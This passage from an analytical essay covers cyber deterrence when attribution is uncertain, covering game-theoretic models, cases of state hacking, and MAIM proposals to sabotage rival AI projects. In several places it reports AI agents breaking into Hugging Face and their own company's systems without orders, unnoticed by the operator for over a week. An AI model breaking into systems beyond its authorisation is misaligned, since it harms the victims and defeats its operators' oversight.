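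An alliance faces a similar trade-off when it decides how many members must agree before it retaliates. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) examines a four-member coalition in which two votes are enough to retaliate. On average, the coalition retaliated against about 92% of real attacks, excluding a case where members judged almost at random.

For example, suppose each of four allies independently votes to retaliate after 80% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. If retaliation requires two votes, the allies retaliate after 97% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. Requiring three votes reduces these rates to 82% and 0.4%. If the allies all rely on the same intelligence, they may all make the same mistake, and requiring extra votes will offer much less protection.

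### When the victim knows but can't respond

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would be willing to retaliate if it knew who was responsible. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, sees cyber deterrence as mainly a matter of political resolve, which better evidence alone can't create. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) analyses cases where the victim may have no good way to respond.

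In their "blame game" there is one attacker and one victim. The attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, for example because the victim can counterattack or because exposure would damage its position abroad. A knowledgeable victim can attribute the attack and tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. Other victims have to guess. Let g be the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C the cost of blaming an invulnerable one, and n the cost of staying silent. A victim that has to guess should blame the attacker when the probability v that it is vulnerable satisfies

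$$v > \frac{C - n}{g + C}$$

Suppose a victim gains 4 from blaming an attacker it can hurt, loses 6 from blaming one it can't, and loses 1 from staying silent. The victim should blame the attacker when the chance that it can hurt the attacker is above 50%. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 4, that threshold falls to 20%. Anger at home can therefore push a government into accusing an attacker that it probably can't hurt.

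An invulnerable attacker always attacks, no matter how well the victim can attribute the attack. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues think Syria probably knew who was responsible, but an accusation it couldn't back up would only have made it look weak.

They conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. That conclusion seems too strong, even in their model. Suppose a vulnerable attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 if blamed, and the victim is too unsure to blame anyone on a guess. The attacker will hold back if it thinks the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is above 25%, so raising that chance from 20% to 30% would prevent the attack.

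Edwards and colleagues do think that peace is more stable when both sides get better at attribution. A country that can't identify its attackers, and doubts that it could hurt its rival, is likely to be attacked and may decide to strike first because it has little to lose. Without better attribution, an accident or a third party's attack can also start a conflict, because the victim may blame its rival, which may then strike back. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was an accident of this kind, although the victim was a company and it waited for an explanation.

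### Boasting about the power to retaliate

A government can display a missile but not a cyberweapon, because revealing the software flaw the weapon exploits lets others fix it. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) ask whether claims nobody can check still deter. Their model resembles that of Baliga and colleagues but has only one attacker. The defender is either strong or weak at retaliating and can freely claim to be either.

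Completely honest claims can't last, because if attackers believed them, one type of defender would gain by lying. But claims can be partly informative when a strong defender always claims strength and a weak one does so only some of the time. The 2019 working paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, compares this with equilibria in which the attacker ignores the claims:

| Example | Chance of attack if the attacker ignores the claims | Chance of attack with partly informative claims | Defender's average payoff (ignored, then informative) |
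|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 77% | 72% | −0.360, then −0.298 |
| "Anti-deterrence" | 26% | 73% | −0.260, then −0.249 |

In the deterrence example the claims help slightly, even though the paper's formulas give an 87% chance of attack after a claim of strength, compared with 41% after an admission of weakness. In this equilibrium, a defender that claims strength retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so the attacker has little reason to refrain from attacking. A defender that admits weakness retaliates only when it has evidence of an attack.

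In the other example, the defender does better even though attacks almost triple. It makes fewer mistakes because more of the attacks it perceives are real, and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to benefit from retaliating. But the improvement is only about 4%, and it requires a defender that can recover 70% to 90% of its losses by retaliating correctly. That might be possible if retaliation interrupts a theft, but it is hard to imagine after an attack on a hospital.

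### Unknown suspects, reckless attackers and long campaigns

Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that all three models have a fixed list of players. A defender with an incomplete list will be too confident that the suspects on it are guilty. In the worked example, A and B each had a 32% chance of being guilty. If there were a third attacker with as many opportunities as each of them and the same behavior, the correct figure would be about 25%. A defender unaware of the third attacker will punish A and B too often and never punish the third.

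Dam studies a different decision, whether to strike a neighbour when unknown parties may also be nearby, a problem best known from fiction about alien civilisations. In one example, where the neighbour is a known aggressor, striking is sure to be better on average, whatever else one believes about the unknown parties, only if the chance that one of them acts is below about 45%. Over a much longer period, the limit falls to 4%. The figures show how quickly a confident conclusion can weaken when the list of players may be incomplete, though the figures themselves don't carry over to cyberattacks.

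Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers are rational, but their model can still include attackers that nobody can deter. An attacker that gains more from an attack than it would lose from punishment will attack whatever the defender threatens. The model doesn't cover groups that want retaliation because they hope to start a wider war, or attackers that misjudge the odds, such as a gang that wrongly believes nobody can trace it.

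Baliga and colleagues also allow only one attack at a time. They argue that the model still works for several attacks if the costs add up and the evidence from each attack is independent. In real campaigns the evidence is often not independent, because attackers reuse servers and tools, which lets investigators combine clues. Repetition also gives attackers more chances to make a revealing mistake. If each attack has an independent 15% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in ten attacks is about 80%. The model may therefore underestimate how well long campaigns can be deterred and be more accurate for a single devastating attack.

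In the model, the punished state also can't retaliate, whereas China does in the essay's scenario. Baliga and colleagues suggest that poor attribution could sometimes limit escalation, because a state punished by mistake may not respond if it can't tell who punished it.

None of these models was built for AI agents, so applying them to AI requires inference. Many new AI-equipped attackers would probably give existing ones more cover, as the third attacker does above. Threatening A and B does nothing to stop agents that attack without orders, and these agents' break-ins act like false alarms about A and B. If such agents raised the chance of seeing the ambiguous signal from 0.05 to 0.15 when neither A nor B has attacked, B's expected penalty in the original example would fall from 0.18 to about 0.06, and a much smaller gain would make an attack worthwhile for B. If this is right, companies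 that keep their agents under control also make it easier for governments to deter deliberate attacks.

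## Can deterrence by punishment work when attribution is uncertain?

Threats of punishment can deter even when attribution is uncertain, but mainly when the attacker has a lot to lose and the attack is serious enough for the victim to spend heavily on finding the culprit. Such threats have done much less to stop spying, theft and political meddling. In many of those cases, governments identified the attacker but imposed penalties it could tolerate.

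### Large attacks and small ones

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution gets easier as attacks get bigger. A serious attack takes long preparation, which gives the attackers more chances to make a mistake, and few groups can mount one. The victim also enlists its spies, police and allies to investigate. A minor intrusion has many possible culprits and may never be properly investigated. Lindsay concluded, in a line Nye quotes, that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". Lieber and Press found a similar pattern in conventional terrorism, where investigators identified the perpetrators more often after deadlier attacks.

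The condition for deterrence, B < C(q − q₀), shows what follows if Lindsay is right. If the victim always imposes a penalty four times the attacker's gain, the condition simplifies to q − q₀ > 1/4. The size of the attack drops out of the condition, leaving only the extra risk of punishment. At this threshold, a thief who runs an extra risk of 5% will carry on, but a government that runs an extra risk of 60% for blacking out a city will be deterred.

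Some attackers also reveal themselves through their demands. A government that cuts off its neighbour's electricity to force it out of a disputed province has to say what it wants, which narrows the list of suspects. Even without proof, the victim can respond by strengthening its hold on the province. This doesn't work against spies and thieves, who want only the data or the money.

Lindsay expected attackers to keep hitting targets just below the most important ones. Nye puts Russia's interference in the 2016 American election in this grey zone. The interference injured nobody and destroyed no property, so it fell short of an armed attack, but it mattered more than most thefts.

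### Restraints other than punishment

Nye thinks people who equate deterrence with punishment overlook much of what holds attackers back. He describes four restraints, which depend on attribution to different degrees.

| Restraint | Why the attacker holds back | Does the victim need to know who attacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The victim will impose costs afterwards | Yes |
| Denial | The attack will probably fail or achieve little | No |
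| Entanglement | The damage would hurt the attacker too | No |
| Norms | Exposure would damage the attacker's reputation | To some extent |

Entanglement means that two countries depend on each other so heavily that harming one harms both. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would also hurt China. North Korea trades so little with the rest of the world that entanglement hardly restrains it.

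Nye prefers a taboo on attacking certain targets to a ban on cyberweapons. Nobody could verify such a ban, because a single line of code may separate a weapon from an ordinary program, and a government could quickly rebuild a stockpile it had destroyed. A rule against damaging power stations or water supplies in peacetime is easier to apply.

He also mentions a penalty that needs no attribution. If the victim publishes the attacker's code, software makers can fix the flaw it exploits, which makes an expensive weapon worthless. AI probably weakens this penalty by making tools cheaper to replace.

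Like threats of retaliation, entanglement and norms do little to stop an AI agent that attacks without orders.

### Constant action instead of threats

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017) make a more radical argument in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*. They argue that threats suit conditions in which rivals mostly keep apart and attacks are rare and recognisable. Rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact, they say, so the United States should operate against its opponents all the time, an approach called persistent engagement. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, describes the aim of persistent engagement as gaining a continuing advantage through cyber operations instead of threatening force.

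Persistent engagement depends less on finding the sponsor, because disabling a server only requires knowing that attackers are using it. It can also improve attribution, since American access to North Korean networks apparently helped solve the Sony case. But a disabled server may belong to an innocent person, such as Karen in Lin's example. A government that finds American software in its networks also has to guess whether it is there to watch, defend or prepare an attack.

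HCSS, a Dutch think tank, warned that the approach could provoke new kinds of retaliation and speed up the spread of offensive cyber tools. The best-known success credited to the approach is from the 2018 American midterm elections. Nye reported in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) that American officials claimed cyber operations had stopped Russia from disrupting the vote. The officials had an interest in saying so, and Russia may have cared less about a midterm than a presidential election.

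Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023) worried that readers of a US military journal might be confused about how persistent engagement fits with deterrence. The confusion is understandable, because the two overlap. Nye thinks persistent engagement can reinforce deterrence, because an opponent who keeps losing servers may decide that attacking is not worth the trouble.

### What happened after governments named the attacker

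Governments have by now punished enough cyberattacks to allow a rough test.

| Attack | Response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese theft of American trade secrets | US charges against five army officers in 2014 and a threat of sanctions in 2015 | China promised to stop. Hacking seemed to fall, but American officials accused China in 2018 of breaking the promise |
| North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures, 2014 | US sanctions in January 2015 | The FBI blamed North Korea for huge thefts from Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026 |
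| Russian interference in the US election, 2016 | A hotline warning, then sanctions and the expulsion of 35 Russian officials | Hacking seemed to slow after the warning, but Russian military intelligence sabotaged the 2018 Winter Olympics |
| SolarWinds, a Russian spying campaign discovered in 2020 | US sanctions and the expulsion of ten Russian officials in 2021 | The hackers, often called Midnight Blizzard, kept spying |
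| Iran's attack on Albanian government systems, 2022 | Albania broke off diplomatic relations | Within days Albania blamed Iran for another attack, on its border systems |

The Chinese case is the most encouraging. China first reacted to the charges by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. But in September 2015, after the United States had floated sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Nye thinks the threat changed what China said, and perhaps what it did. China had a lot of trade to lose, and the demand was clear and narrow, leaving both countries free to spy on each other's governments.

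The 2016 warning went over a hotline that connects American and Russian centres for reducing nuclear risk. Obama administration officials called the apparent slowdown in Russian hacking a success for deterrence. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved most of its aims, in which case it gave up almost nothing by obeying the warning.

Military strikes in response to hacking are much rarer. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire that weekend, so the strike is weak evidence of whether bombs deter hackers in peacetime.

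Most of the failures in the table happened because C in the formula was small, and had little to do with doubt about the culprit. Officers whom the United States charges can stay in Russia or China, expelled spies can work from home, and North Korea was already under heavy sanctions. If a state stands to gain billions from a theft and expects only more sanctions, perfect attribution won't stop it. The Binance theft is therefore a problem for Lindsay's argument. The FBI named the culprit in this enormous theft within two days, but North Korea had apparently concluded from its earlier thefts that it could tolerate being blamed.

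The record still fits a narrower version of Lindsay's claim. None of these attacks killed large numbers of people, and the victims' responses were correspondingly mild. A state considering an attack that would shut down hospitals can't be sure that the victim would respond only with sanctions.

### Counting attacks that never happened

People have warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, and Nye asks whether deterrence is the reason none has happened. Fear of retaliation is one explanation, but he also points out that a cyberattack on infrastructure is harder than it looks in films. Defenders may fix the flaw before the attacker can exploit it, the damage may not last, and the attacker can't assess it as easily as damage to a bombed airfield. A state may also have had no reason to attack.

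Successful threats leave very little evidence. A country might have ten enemies, nine of which hold back because they fear punishment, while the tenth attacks. Another country might make no threats, have one enemy, and also suffer one attack. Anyone who compares only the number of attacks will conclude that the first country's threats achieved nothing.

Poor detection can also make attacks appear to fall when they haven't. If hackers carry out 100 thefts every year, and investigators notice 60 one year but only 20 the next because the hackers have learned to hide better, thefts will appear to have fallen by two thirds. This could explain part of the apparent drop in Chinese hacking after 2015, since a group that fears charges has good reason to become more careful whether or not it intends to stop.

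In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto finds that a lack of data about real operations holds back research on the subject. The most useful evidence would come from inside the attacker's government, such as the minutes of a meeting where officials decided against an attack, but intelligence agencies that obtain such records seldom publish them.

In an experiment reported in *Pick Your Poison*, Jardine and Porter asked participants to choose between hypothetical responses to cyberattacks. Participants were less willing to support severe retaliation when attribution was uncertain. This reluctance weakens the threat of punishment, but it also makes a mistaken war less likely. However, the participants were not national leaders in a crisis, and Baxter's terrorism cases suggest that governments often use force before they know who was responsible.

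### Can a small group now do great harm?

Lindsay's argument partly depends on serious attacks being difficult, as Stuxnet was. If one person with a team of AI agents could build something like it, there would be many more suspects and fewer accomplices who might talk or make a mistake.

Some evidence from 2026 supports this. The lone operator whom Acronis investigated targeted hundreds of organisations, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders. But neither attack caused physical destruction. AI agents also can't easily supply the inside knowledge and test equipment that Stuxnet required. Georgia Tech's *Associate Professor Jon Lindsay's New Book* describes Lindsay's more recent view that success in spying and subversion depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context. He argues that hackers need clandestine organisations and vulnerable institutions. AI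 may do some of the organisation's work, but it doesn't give an outsider access to a closed factory.

The other half of the argument is stronger. A small group that blacked out a city would still face an enormous investigation, with far more resources than a stolen password gets. Model providers would search their records, and foreign police would be more willing to help.

The limit on how severely an individual can be punished is a more serious weakness. A state that attacks a city risks its army, its economy and its leaders' lives, while an individual can lose only money, liberty or life. If an extortionist values a successful attack at 100 and counts prison as a loss of 60, even certain punishment won't deter them, so better attribution can't fix the problem. States may also hide behind individual attackers. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* describes hackers who mix criminal and geopolitical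 aims, which makes it harder to tell state sabotage from crime.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some writers want to use deterrence to control the development of AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

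A state would begin with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as by corrupting training data or making computer chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could cut power to data centres through open cyberattacks, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues see secrecy as an advantage in the early steps, where they expect "minimal diplomatic fallout". Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so a rival might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

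This is hard to reconcile with their other advice, that each side must know the other is ready to attack and must not misread an attack. Secret sabotage can delay a project without deterring anyone. While the Iranians mistook Stuxnet's damage for ordinary faults, it could not have shown them that another state objected to their programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteurs are. They are right about the basic incentive. A project that costs 30 and has a 50% chance of producing something worth 100 is worth 20 on average. If sabotage halves the chance of success, the average falls to −5, whichever country is responsible. This makes MAIM closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment.

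Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as sabotage would, since it loses the project either way. With the same numbers, this is wrong before the project starts, because a state that stays out keeps its 30. The objection is much stronger once the state has spent the money. Carrying on is then worth 25 and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat can't persuade it to stop.

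Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't end a rival's project. A determined rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. They add that if the rival rejected all talks and fortified itself, other states would at least learn what it intended. That inference is risky, because a frightened government with no plan to dominate anyone would also want to protect its data centres from sabotage.

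### Was it sabotage, and did anyone cross the line?

Attribution matters more after a project fails. Suppose 10% of training runs at a national laboratory are sabotaged, 80% of sabotaged runs fail, and 20% of the other runs fail. When a run fails, the chance that it was sabotaged is about 31%. If officials start out believing that rivals sabotage 30% of runs, they would put that chance at 63%. An open policy of threatening sabotage raises officials' starting estimate, so it makes accidents look more suspicious.

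OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research computers. A government laboratory expecting foreign sabotage might at first have mistaken a similar break-in for the work of a rival's hackers. Ordinary malicious software can also cause false alarms. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* cites a worm that reached US military networks in 2008 as a possible example.

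Even if the victim is certain that sabotage occurred, it still has to identify the saboteur. The United States might blame China for an attack by Russia, which has a weaker AI industry and might gain from a quarrel between the two leading AI powers. Lin notes that attackers in general can't be sure of staying hidden, and this applies to saboteurs too, but the framed country may not be able to prove its innocence in time.

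States that threaten sabotage have their own attribution problem, because they must decide whether a rival has done anything to warrant it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that a nuclear attack is a much clearer line. From outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look like one that answers customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this difficulty, and Rehman and colleagues fear that states with poor intelligence would attack too soon. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, includes a clearly communicated red line among the necessary conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM in its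 current form falls short of these conditions.

A vague rule about what triggers retaliation is tolerable when everyone can see what happened, but in MAIM the rule and the facts may both be unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity. They note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the grid may have been spared for other reasons. They also note that courts apply vague words like "reasonable" every day, but a court hears evidence before it decides what was reasonable.

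Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They recommend inspections, talks about red lines and AI systems that could check a data centre without revealing its secrets. Those measures would help, but they depend on rivals cooperating. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND critique, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

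### Choosing which mistake to risk

Every policy for responding to a doubtful attack makes some mistakes less likely and others more so.

| Policy | Main benefit | Mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the response to confidence | Fewer severe blows against the innocent | Many small penalties for innocent suspects, or none for a well-hidden attacker |
| Waiting for evidence | Fewer misidentifications | Letting an attack continue or the culprit escape |
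| Joint international attribution | A more persuasive accusation | Naming nobody, because the partners can't agree |
| Hotlines for disowning accidents | Less retaliation for accidents | Believing a guilty government's excuse |
| Relying on denial | No need to name a culprit | Letting attackers try again at little cost |

Reducing the penalty in proportion to the doubt works badly, because the punishment can fall mostly on innocent parties. Suppose the full penalty is 40 and ten suspects in ten separate cases are each 30% likely to be guilty. Each would suffer a penalty of 12, so on average three guilty parties would suffer 36 in total and seven innocent ones 84. Baliga and colleagues advise holding back when the evidence is weak, which avoids this. But a government can sensibly act on weaker evidence when it can undo the damage. Freezing money therefore requires less certainty than a lethal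 response, because the government can return the money if the owner is innocent. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a British study of how to deter a second life-threatening cyberattack, favours a range of responses tailored to the opponent.

Being confident about who carried out an attack doesn't settle how severe the response should be. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that cyberattacks work indirectly, in several stages and often for several purposes, so it is hard to judge how much the attacker is to blame for the results. Rid and Buchanan similarly point out that a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much worse, or an accident during spying. With AI agents, it could also be an accident that involved no government.

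Waiting to retaliate is worthwhile when the extra accuracy prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose three months of investigation would cut the chance of striking the wrong country from 30% to 5%. If such a mistake would do 100 units of harm, waiting prevents 25 units on average, so a government should wait if the delay would do less harm than that. It usually would once the attack has stopped, as the Hugging Face attack had. If the attack is still under way, the government can block it during the investigation.

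Joint attribution mainly helps persuade outsiders. Edwards and colleagues note that governments have an incentive to exaggerate how well they can trace attacks, so outsiders have reason to distrust a single country's claim. A statement from several governments is more convincing if each has examined the evidence separately. But the governments may need months to agree on what to publish, and the one with the most trade to lose may insist on leaving out the culprit's name.

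The American–Russian hotline carried a warning in 2016. A government could also use such a line to admit that a company in its country lost control of an agent, report that the agent has been stopped, and share the logs. An early admission is evidence that the harm was accidental. Suppose that honest governments report 60% of accidents before anyone accuses them, and that guilty governments invent such a story equally early for 10% of the attacks they order. A victim who had thought an accident and an attack equally likely would then be 86% sure that it was an accident. Once governments know that early admissions make an accident seem more likely, more guilty ones will make them, so the victim should still ask for the logs and for compensation. A hotline is also useless if the operator doesn't know what its agents have done, as was the case at OpenAI for more than a week.

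Deterrence by denial avoids the risk of misidentifying the attacker. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to advanced AI as a whole and argue that the United States should concentrate on resilience however the technology develops.

Its weakness is that an attacker who fears no punishment can keep trying. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts, and AI agents let attackers make many attempts with little effort. Binance said it had stopped dozens of North Korean attempts in 2026, but one succeeded.
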